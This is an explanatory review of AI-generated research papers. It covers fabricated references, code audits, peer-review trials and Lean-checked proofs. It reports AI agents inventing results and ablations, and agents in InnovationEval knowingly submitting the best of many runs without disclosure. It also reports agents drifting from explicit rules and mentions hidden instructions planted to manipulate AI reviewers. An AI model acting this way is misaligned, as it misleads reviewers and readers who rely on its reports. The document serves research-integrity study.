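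AI reviewers may be most useful when they can read a paper's code, which human reviewers often don't have time to do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One paper reported testing a brain model on 1,000 random divisions of its data, but GPT-5.2 read the code and found only 68 fixed divisions, one for each brain region. It also found seven predictors where the paper reported nine. The expert who assessed this review praised it for examining the code and data as well as the manuscript.

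*The More You Automate, the Less You See* recommends that journals and conferences require both code and complete logs for AI-generated papers. Code can expose leaked test data or a metric that the program never calculated. Logs can show unsuccessful runs that the paper left out. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes letting reviewers click on a sentence to see the code, command, log and result behind it. It also warns that submitted files may contain hidden instructions to manipulate an AI reviewer, so the reviewing software should treat the files as untrusted.

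Requiring the files does not ensure that they are checked reliably. Agents4Science used Claude Code to audit code, and *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that its team's accepted submission passed such an audit. But FabScore found fabrications in more than half of the accepted papers it examined.

Code audits can also raise false alarms. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) rated another submission high risk, partly because its code used GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which the auditor said did not exist. OpenAI had released all four before the audit. The report was right that the submission contained no experimental results, only a link to an outside website. Two AI judges can disagree about whether a paper passes an integrity check, even when given the same files.

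Tang and colleagues concluded that current automated reviewers are not designed to detect fabricated content. To evaluate FARS, they recruited human experts to judge the papers' scientific quality and added a separate integrity audit based on the underlying files.

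## Counts of false references in the published literature

False references are easier to count than invented results. Public databases such as OpenAlex and Crossref list most academic works, so a program can look up millions of references by title, authors and often an identifier, without having to understand the papers that cite them. Nobody can count invented results across the whole scientific literature, because most papers come without the code and logs that would expose them.

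A search can fail to find a real work because the citing authors mistyped its title, the software misread the title, or the databases don't list the work. Well over 99% of references in most collections are real, so even if searches miss only a small share of them, false alarms can outnumber false references.

### The audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) covers 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. Some of the papers came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities), which are preprint servers that publish papers before peer review. The rest were a random 10% of recent papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

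As Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, they excluded references without a title (18.2%) and checked the rest in three steps:

1. **Database search:** Software compared each title with the 20 most similar records in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It accepted a record if the titles differed by at most three characters, if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one, or if the differences came to no more than a tenth of the titles' combined length. This step matched 95.1% of the references.
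2. **Cleaning:** GPT-4o-mini removed news articles, reports and other non-academic sources from the unmatched references, and extracted the remaining titles again in case the software had misread them. After a second search, 1.54% were still unmatched.
3. **Google Scholar:** The researchers accepted a reference if Google Scholar listed the work itself, had a citation entry for it with at least three citations, or showed the exact title in at least three records.

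Some real works fail all three steps, so the researchers did not classify each unmatched reference as real or false. They measured how much the unmatched share had risen since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their model is

*U* = α + *ε*ₜ + *γ*ᵥ + error

where *U* is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one. The term *ε*ₜ is the change between November 2022 and month *t*, and *γ*ᵥ allows for cited journals and conferences that the databases always cover poorly. Multiplying *ε*ₜ by the number of references in that month gives the estimated number of false ones.

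Suppose 0.3% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.7% in a later month with a million references. If the mix of journals stayed the same, the estimate would be 4,000 false references. The method cannot identify which 4,000 of the 7,000 unmatched references are false.

| Source | Estimated share false, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
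| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 false references. The data end in August, so the researchers projected the last four months from an exponential growth curve. Those months make up more than a third of the total because the curve rises. Nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central. That portion must have been scaled up from the 10% sample, because it implies about ten times as many references per month as the sample contains.

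To test the method, eight students searched the internet for 100 unmatched references from each source. The share they judged nonexistent agreed with the estimates within the margin of error, which can be about ten percentage points for samples of this size. Zhao and colleagues think the total is probably a minimum because their matching rules are lenient. For example, a real title with invented authors counts as a match, and so does a false reference that already appears in three papers.

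### Where false references cluster

The rise comes mainly from papers with a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors accept a mixture of real and invented references from a language model without checking them all.

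Rates of false references are highest in the social sciences and computer science, and in papers by one author or a small team. On arXiv, the last authors of papers with unmatched references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those of similar papers without them. Subfields with more AI-assisted writing, as estimated by detection software, tended to have more false references (a correlation of 0.44).

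Screening removes only some false references. Papers that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of false references found in accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8% of such references still passed moderation. When bioRxiv preprints later appeared in journals, about 85% of their false references remained. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *GHOSTCITE* that 77% of the 30 peer reviewers who responded to their survey did not check references thoroughly.

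### The Lancet study of PubMed Central

A research letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, also published in May 2026, covers nearly 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the researchers checked 97.1 million references that carried an identifier. Their software retrieved the work registered under each identifier and compared it with the reference. If the two did not match, the software applied further filters and then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of these listed the cited work, and as a reference error if the work existed but had a different identifier.

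The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 references checked. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose more than twelvefold, from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025, and reached 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference grew somewhat less, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Most affected papers had one or two, but in one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist.

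The system's measured precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 references were real works. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the researchers did not measure recall, the share of false references that the system catches. How many it missed is therefore unknown.

Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers when the researchers checked in February 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. Judging by the yearly rates, most of these papers were probably from 2025 or later, so publishers had had little time to notice. In a commentary on the study, two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, called for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. But Topaz preferred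 corrections for papers with one or two false references that do not affect the main findings.

### Why the two totals differ

The *Lancet* total covers more than three years, but Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many false references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone.

| | Zhao and colleagues | *Lancet* letter |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Preprints and biomedical articles | Biomedical articles |
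| References checked | Those with a title | Those with a PubMed identifier |
| Counted as false | The rise in unmatched titles since November 2022 | References whose identifier did not match and whose title was in no database |
| Total | 146,932 in 2025 (estimate) | 4,046 from January 2023 to February 2026 |

The wider range of papers explains only a small part of the gap, because the two studies' estimates also differ for PubMed Central. The *Lancet* rate for late 2025 works out to about 0.013% of the references checked, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for August, about 20 times as high.

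The identifier rule probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two rates for PubMed Central. A nonexistent work has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the *Lancet* study could detect a false reference only if it carried another work's identifier. The study excluded the 23% of references without an identifier, where false ones are likely to be more common. If about 1.1% of these were false, the two rates would agree, but neither study tested this.

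The definitions differ too. The *Lancet* study applied several filters to avoid accusing authors wrongly, which probably removed some false references. Zhao and colleagues counted the whole rise in unmatched titles, whatever its cause, so a real work with a heavily altered title could add to their total. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) notes that both studies found a clear increase, although neither could prove that a language model had produced any particular reference. The evidence is therefore stronger for a sharp rise than for either total.

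### Real references that look invented

A count of untraceable citations can greatly overstate how many are fabricated. A preprint from January 2026 reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced, and took this as a sign of widespread fabrication. Its revised version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), found that none of the 939 suspect citations was fabricated.

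Two of the faults were in the software. The original audit read the references from PDF files, and its search for DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) often captured text that followed the identifier, so the lookup failed. The software also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. For the re-audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the papers' source files, never treated a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist, and judged unresolved cases by hand. This left 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%.

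The first audit had also missed real fabrications. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which it had extracted nothing. Nine of the 13 were hybrids, which combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and a changed title or venue. Two hybrids had the real work's arXiv identifier. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine hybrids, so a more careful program might still have missed them.

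In conference studies, the count of false references depends heavily on checking by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers, but the researchers confirmed a false reference in only 295 of them (10%). They confirmed one or more in 5% of papers with a single flagged reference and 61% of those with four, because software errors seldom affect several entries in the same list.

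Even a reference confirmed as false may refer to a real work. Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as false if they found a similar paper but at least two details, such as the venue and page numbers, were wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, uses a stricter rule that requires both verifiably fabricated details and a failed manual search for the work. A careless reference to a real paper could count as false under the first rule but not the second.

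Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million citations at eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 as invalid, and they confirmed 739 of these, including 135 that cited traceable works with wrong details. The same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix appeared in 16 papers. It may have come from the citation button on OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use for peer review. People can spread a false title by copying it, even if they don't use a language model.

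Invalid citations existed before ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues found them in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 and in 1.61% in 2025, an increase of about 80%. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) ignored minor errors and found no invalid citations at four supercomputing conferences in 2021, but 38 in 2025, spread over 13 of 353 papers. Some of the 38 referred to real works but reworded their titles.

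One cited title existed online only as an unfinished paper with empty figures. Someone had uploaded it to ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, on the submission deadline of the paper that cited it. This reference could have passed a check that searched only for the title.

How a false reference is defined can also change the results for the same conference. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that roughly one in 20 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences had at least two likely false references. Xu and colleagues found invalid citations in only 0.57% of USENIX papers from 2020 to 2025. Their study also covered earlier years and compared only titles, whereas Russinovich and colleagues also counted references with largely wrong author lists.

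Badalova and Mayr tested five programs for checking references, including RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues built for their audit. The test used 104 references from three documents, and 33 of the references were false or had other serious problems.

| Program | Problem references found (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
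| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |

These error rates would be a serious problem in ordinary papers, where false references are much rarer. If 40 out of 10,000 references were false, about the rate estimated for arXiv, a program with HalluCiteChecker's error rates would find about 22 of them and wrongly flag about 2,800 real ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged references would be false. Three documents are too few to estimate these rates precisely, and RefChecker probably made fewer errors in the conference audit, which used a narrower definition. But the results show why someone should check flagged references by hand before anyone is penalized.

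### Papers by people and papers by pipelines

Most papers in these collections come from human researchers, some of whom used AI to write or to find references. The rates therefore can't be applied to papers from manuscript pipelines, which have widely varying rates of false references. In the Chain-of-Evidence audit, for example, two systems had no false references, while a fifth of DeepScientist's references did not exist.

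The counts also cannot show how a particular false reference arose. The *Lancet* letter lists uncritical use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) as possible causes. None of the papers that Bienz and colleagues examined acknowledged using AI to generate citations, although the conferences required authors to disclose AI use. One genuine reference had a web link with a tag that ChatGPT adds.

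A low rate of false references does not show that a paper's claims are supported. A pipeline can look up every reference and still invent an ablation study, as Jr. AI Scientist did. A real source may also fail to support the sentence that cites it, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect.

Counts of false references may become less informative as models improve. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent an entire citation, but its citations still had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. If false references increasingly resemble İlter's hybrids, audits that search only for titles may miss more of them.

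### Rules at arXiv and the conferences

arXiv announced its penalty in May 2026. FlowingData (2026) quotes a post by Thomas Dietterich, chair of its computer science section, which explains that every author is responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it. Authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. After the ban, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, arXiv will accept their papers only if another outlet has accepted them first.

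False references in a paper can lead to a ban from arXiv. So can a leftover remark from the model, such as one telling the author to insert the actual results (CERN Courier, 2026). A placeholder that helps during drafting is therefore a risk if it remains in the submitted paper. arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, and readers can file complaints. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

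The main AI conferences also hold authors responsible, but their published rules differ in detail:

- **NeurIPS:** The 2025 policy of NeurIPS requires all content to be correct and gives "no citations of non-existent material" as an example. Authors need not declare a language model that they used only for writing, editing or formatting.
- **ICLR:** For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model and prohibited false or misleading claims, whether or not they used one. It rejects papers with extensive undisclosed use without a full review, and lists hallucinated references among the common results of careless use.
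- **ACL:** The 2026 conference rejected the more than 100 accepted papers in which it had found nonexistent references. ACL applied the rule whether a person or a language model had written the reference, and human experts confirmed each case. The authors could submit their papers again through the normal process.

NeurIPS and ICLR both treat hallucinated citations as grounds for rejection or retraction, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

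Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic penalties because authors may copy a false reference from a database or reference manager that they have good reason to trust. They recommend giving authors tools to check their references before submission. Automatic checks can be cheap. Russinovich and colleagues paid about four cents per paper to scan the papers from one conference. Checking the flagged references by hand takes far longer. Xu and colleagues needed a team of 16 for about a month to check the 2,530 references that their software had flagged.

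## Expert judgements and case reports on whole papers

Automated audits mostly compare a paper with its files. They seldom test whether an experiment was worth running or whether the conclusion follows from it, unless a scientist has written those questions into a rubric, as in *Into the Unknown*. An expert on the subject can judge both, but may need days for one paper. Published case reports therefore cover only a few papers each, so they can show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are.

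### The first independent test of the AI Scientist

Beel, Kan and Baumgart ran the original AI Scientist with GPT-4o and reported the results in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (early 2025). They gave the system a small film-recommendation program and two ideas for reducing the energy use of such programs. The system added ten ideas of its own. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and the system wrote a manuscript about each of the other seven.

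Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Four had structural faults, such as missing figures or the leftover template text "Conclusions Here". The manuscripts cited a median of five works, and only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later.

One experiment concerned cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy by splitting the data into parts and testing on each part in turn. A variant called e-fold cross-validation saves energy by adjusting the number of parts. The system planned to try two, three, four and five parts, but its code always used two. The system also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison. The variant then appeared to perform better than the standard method. Beel and colleagues call this impossible because the variant can only save energy and at best match the standard result. A code audit could have found the fixed setting,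 but recognising that the result made no sense required knowledge of the method.

The system also classed all twelve ideas as new, including e-fold cross-validation. Earlier papers had described that method under the same name and were in Semantic Scholar, which the system searched. Another manuscript claimed that its algorithm was energy-efficient because training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use rose.

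The AI Scientist's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but largely for the wrong reasons. It criticized them for using a single dataset, a limit of the program the researchers had supplied, and missed the serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten papers by human researchers, although conferences had accepted five of the ten. Its seven rejections are therefore weak evidence that it could recognize bad work.

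These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from only seven manuscripts, all based on one older model, one dataset and one starting program. If the seven were a random sample, the share of manuscripts with wrong numbers could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. FabScore later found fabrications in 43% of 30 papers from the same system, which is within that range but uses a different definition.

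### The AI Scientist's peer-review trial

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that three papers generated by the second version of the AI Scientist were submitted for peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organizers' consent. The workshop was about the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones.

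One of the three papers, which reported a negative result in keeping with the theme, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The other two scored below the threshold. The developers had decided beforehand to withdraw all three papers because they did not want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on standards for such work. The highest-scoring paper was therefore never formally accepted, although the organizers said it very probably would have been.

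The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers. People had also chosen the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit the text of the papers. They selected the final three partly because the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea, which removed some of the mismatches between method and code that automated audits often find. The trial showed that the system could produce a paper good enough for a workshop, but not how often it would do so without human selection.

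The paper passed review despite an overlap between its training and test data and a misreading of a curve. The developers, not the reviewers, found these errors. They also reviewed all three papers internally and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise two wider objections to using blind peer review as a test. A developer could cheaply generate and submit many papers, then report only the successes. Review decisions also depend heavily on chance. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

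### Papers graded by researchers who knew the question

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues proposed a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. An AI agent receives the main question of a paper that is not yet public, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the agent's attempt. The graders have spent months on the problem, and the agent cannot find their answer online.

The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on how to structure and control the personas that language models adopt and one on how to detect shifts in the data given to a model for tables. For each paper's research question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model and a separate budget for GPUs. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

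| Reviewer | Personas paper | Tabular-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who had worked on the question | Reject (2 out of 6) | Strong reject (1 out of 6) |
| Agent's own reviewer, final round | Weak reject (4 out of 10) | Weak reject (4 out of 10) |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer, two reviews per paper | Accept | Accept |

The Stanford reviewer reviewed earlier drafts, so the comparison is inexact. Still, it was the most lenient reviewer available, and both agents cited its verdicts in their final reports.

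The human graders praised the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting. They mainly objected that the experiments were poorly chosen and that the conclusions did not follow from them. In one paper, the agent tested several signals from inside a tabular model, found that they did not reveal a shift, and concluded that no internal signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's reviewer noticed the leap but listed it among many lesser complaints.

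Kirgis and colleagues used the agents' logs to identify five recurring failures:

- **Poor judgement about publishable research:** The agents relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- **Uncreative responses to problems:** When reviewers criticized the design of a study, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning it.
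- **Failure to backtrack:** The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline but never tried a fundamentally new one.
- **Poor awareness of resources:** Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project finished seven hours before a deadline.
- **Instruction drift:** The agents gradually stopped following explicit rules. Both final papers exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

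The researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments to make a paper more convincing. Before the runs, seven of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would cherry-pick or manipulate its results. When one agent's fairer comparison with a rival method overturned its paper's main claim, the agent dropped the claim. The agents' helpers (subagents) did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft.

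The writing agent in Jr. AI Scientist responded to similar criticism by inventing ablations. The agents in the shadow evaluations could run the missing experiments, used a newer model, and were told to check results, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

The finding also doesn't show that every number in the two papers was right, since an agent can be open about its failures and still copy a value from the wrong run. *Into the Unknown* tested nine agents, and all 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 failed on integrity. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, whereas that benchmark also fails papers for numbers or descriptions that do not match the files.

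Two papers are too few to support a general failure rate, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders were also coauthors of the study and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some experts thought the system's software gave the agent too little guidance, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* report. Kirgis and colleagues had partly tested this objection by repeating the tabular-data task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent found a real dataset with a shift and honestly reported a negative result, but most of the failures recurred. It also used up its model budget in just over two days, most of it before it began testing a candidate solution on a larger scale.

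### Undisclosed selection in InnovationEval

An agent can also mislead readers without inventing anything. InnovationEval, published by the research organization Epoch AI in October 2026, tests whether agents can discover a new machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the model has never seen. The comparison technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of the technique's performance gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

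Even some of the smaller gains were doubtful, because the agents behind them submitted the best of many near-identical runs for each dataset, with little or no disclosure. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who cite the full Epoch AI report, the transcripts show that the agents were aware of the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed any selection the task did not allow.

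For example, suppose the accuracy of repeated runs of an unchanged method is normally distributed, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of ten runs will average about 71.5%, so comparing it with a single run will show an average gain of about 1.5 points, although the method has not improved. If the agent picks the best run separately for each dataset, the false gain can appear on all of them, which makes it look more convincing.

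Each selected number comes from a real run, so all of them could pass a check that traces values to their source. InnovationEval found this behavior on one research problem, so its frequency in other work is unknown.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, software can do much more of the expert's work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) notes that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so readers at least know roughly how many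 attempts it took to produce these results.

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. None of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) explains that software checks each step of a formal proof against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. But in 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

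If a complete proof passes the check, the theorem in the code follows from Lean's axioms, so readers don't have to verify each step or trust the person or AI that wrote it. A sign error that broke the argument would stop the proof from passing. Lean can have bugs, and Xena mentions one that affected its reliability, but the check is still far stricter than ordinary peer review.

A reader must still confirm that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

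*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of a theorem about nothing.

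For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily think that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

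Checking the statement can itself be hard. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Still, the proof is strong evidence that the definitions are right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

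A paper can be correct and still raise other concerns. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that mathematicians complained in August 2026 that OpenAI's earlier work had broken academic norms.

### Why experiments have no equivalent

A formal proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, so a computer can check it without knowing how anyone found it. An experimental claim is about something that happened, such as a program reaching a certain accuracy on certain data. Logic alone cannot establish that the run took place or what it produced, so an auditor needs trustworthy records or must repeat the experiment.

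For research done entirely on computers, rerunning the experiment is the closest equivalent to checking a proof. With the same code, data, software and random seed, a rerun may reproduce a reported number exactly. But a rerun of the e-fold experiment would still have used two parts each time and could have reproduced the same impossible advantage.

With Lean, a mathematical reader can check the theorem and its definitions instead of the proof, which is usually much longer. A reader of an experimental paper still has to judge the data, the code, the choice of runs and the step from the results to the conclusion. Researchers usually test a method on a few datasets and draw conclusions about others, so even a complete set of files with nothing fabricated cannot prove that the conclusion is true.

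## Trials of literature retrieval before writing

Code audits, peer review and expert assessment examine a paper after a pipeline has written it. Literature retrieval comes before writing and gives the pipeline real publications to use instead of the model's memory. It can find relevant work, confirm that the work exists, and confirm that it says what the draft will claim. Most trials measure whether the pipeline finds relevant work or whether the cited work exists, both of which a program can check against a reference list or a database. Checking content is harder because a person or program has to read the cited work and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

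### PaperOrchestra's search

In the PaperOrchestra system of Song and colleagues, the search starts from the outline. The outline agent lists broad topics for the introduction, narrower groups of methods for the related-work section, and every dataset, baseline and metric that will need a citation. The literature step then has four parts:

1. **Search:** Up to ten calls to Gemini 3 Flash run at once, using Google to propose candidate papers.
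2. **Matching:** Software looks up each candidate in Semantic Scholar. It accepts a record if the two titles score above 70 out of 100 for similarity, with bonus points if the years agree.
3. **Filtering:** The software drops papers without an abstract, papers published after a cutoff date, and duplicates. In the tests, the cutoff was the month of the conference's submission deadline.
4. **Drafting:** The writing agent receives the abstracts and publication details. It may cite only papers on this list, and it must cite at least 90% of them.

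The title rule is lenient. Two invented titles, "Graph networks for traffic forecasting" and "Graph networks for weather forecasting", would score about 85, so if only the weather paper existed, it could replace the traffic paper. The bibliography would still contain only real works, because the software builds each entry from the database record, but some might not be the papers that were searched for.

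The cutoff date excludes later work, but not an early version of the paper the system is trying to reconstruct. The original GOAL paper on routing and scheduling appeared as a preprint in June 2024, four months before the cutoff for its conference. The search could therefore have found it, although an abstract would probably not have supplied the formula missing from the sparse summary.

### More references, but few more essential ones

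In Song and colleagues' test, the original papers cited about 59 works on average. A language model had sorted them into essential works, such as baselines and datasets, and optional background.

| System | References per paper (CVPR / ICLR) | Essential references found | Optional references found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperOrchestra | 48 / 46 | 64% / 54% | 16% / 16% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 14 / 14 | 36% / 34% | 3% / 3% |
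| Single call to a language model | 11 / 10 | 61% / 48% | 3% / 3% |

PaperOrchestra came much closer to the length of a human reference list, but its advantage on essential references was small. The CVPR papers had about 15 essential references each, of which PaperOrchestra found roughly 9.4 and the single call 9.0. Essential works may be easy to identify without a thorough search, since the experimental log already names the baselines and datasets.

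The averages also imply that only about 16 of PaperOrchestra's 48 references in a CVPR draft appeared in the original paper, compared with about 10 of 11 for the single call. The other 32 may well be relevant, because researchers choose from many suitable works. But PaperOrchestra has to cite 90% of the list, so the length of its bibliography partly reflects that rule and is weak evidence that the paper needed each source.

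Human researchers clearly preferred PaperOrchestra's literature reviews to those of the other two systems. They rated its reviews as equal to or better than those in the original papers in 43% of comparisons. One of the AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated PaperOrchestra more favorably, giving its literature reviews for CVPR papers an average of 78 out of 100 and the originals 71.

### Reading papers before the experiments

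Meng and colleagues' system, ScientistOne, searches the literature before designing experiments. It starts from two to four papers on the topic and follows their references and citations through Semantic Scholar for up to two steps, producing 2,000 to 5,000 candidates. A language model scores each candidate from 1 to 5 for the relevance of its method and of its problem, and keeps about 500. If fewer than five are closely related to the topic, the process stops, because the starting papers were probably a poor choice.

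Over three rounds, agents then read up to 100 full papers, take structured notes and group them into 5 to 15 possible research directions. Another search around the chosen direction adds 20 to 30 sets of notes. The resulting brief lists the best known results, baselines, metrics, an ablation plan and 25 to 40 references, each linked to notes taken from the cited paper.

Literature retrieval can affect the research as well as the text. If ScientistOne finds a strong baseline in the literature, it can still run that baseline. PaperOrchestra receives a finished experimental log, so it can only cite the baselines it finds.

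### How much retrieval reduces false references

Meng and colleagues checked 337 references in ScientistOne's papers and found no false ones. In the same audit, 21% of DeepScientist's references were false, the highest rate among the five systems. All five used the same language model, so a better model cannot explain the difference. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher, which had the two highest rates, wrote references from the model's memory.

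Reading full papers does not seem necessary for a clean bibliography. AI Scientist-v2 also had no false references among its 159 entries, which it took from stored search results. AutoResearchClaw searched several databases, and its three false entries all came from a faulty list supplied with the software. The comparison suggests that most of the benefit comes from looking works up in a database, but it is not a controlled test, since the systems differed in many other ways. Even if the entries were independent, zero false entries out of 337 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.

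In *Closing the empirical loop*, first released in August 2025, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues removed retrieval from a single system. The system's AI agents designed and wrote up three psychology studies with data from human participants. The agents could search academic databases and ask questions across many papers or about one paper in detail. They examined about 1,000 to 3,000 publications per study and cited 40 to 50.

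Without retrieval, the system's output contained an average of six false references, compared with none in the full system. Its most recent source dated from 2019 on average, compared with 2025 with retrieval. This is more direct evidence that retrieval prevents false references, and it also shows that a system relying on memory can miss years of research.

The full system also checked every reference against doi.org, which redirects each DOI to its publication, before adding the reference to the manuscript. The agents could then correct or remove references that failed. The test removed retrieval rather than this check, so it does not show how many errors the check would catch alone.

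A working DOI is weak evidence for a citation if nobody checks that it leads to the intended paper. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) explain in *MuninAI* that if a research assistant accepted only DOIs, a model that did not know the right one would supply a plausible one, which might belong to a different real paper. The assistant could then quote that paper accurately and pass every later check, even though the user had asked about another one. Their system therefore also accepts titles, which people can recognize more easily, and records any DOI that appears in neither the user's request nor an earlier search result.

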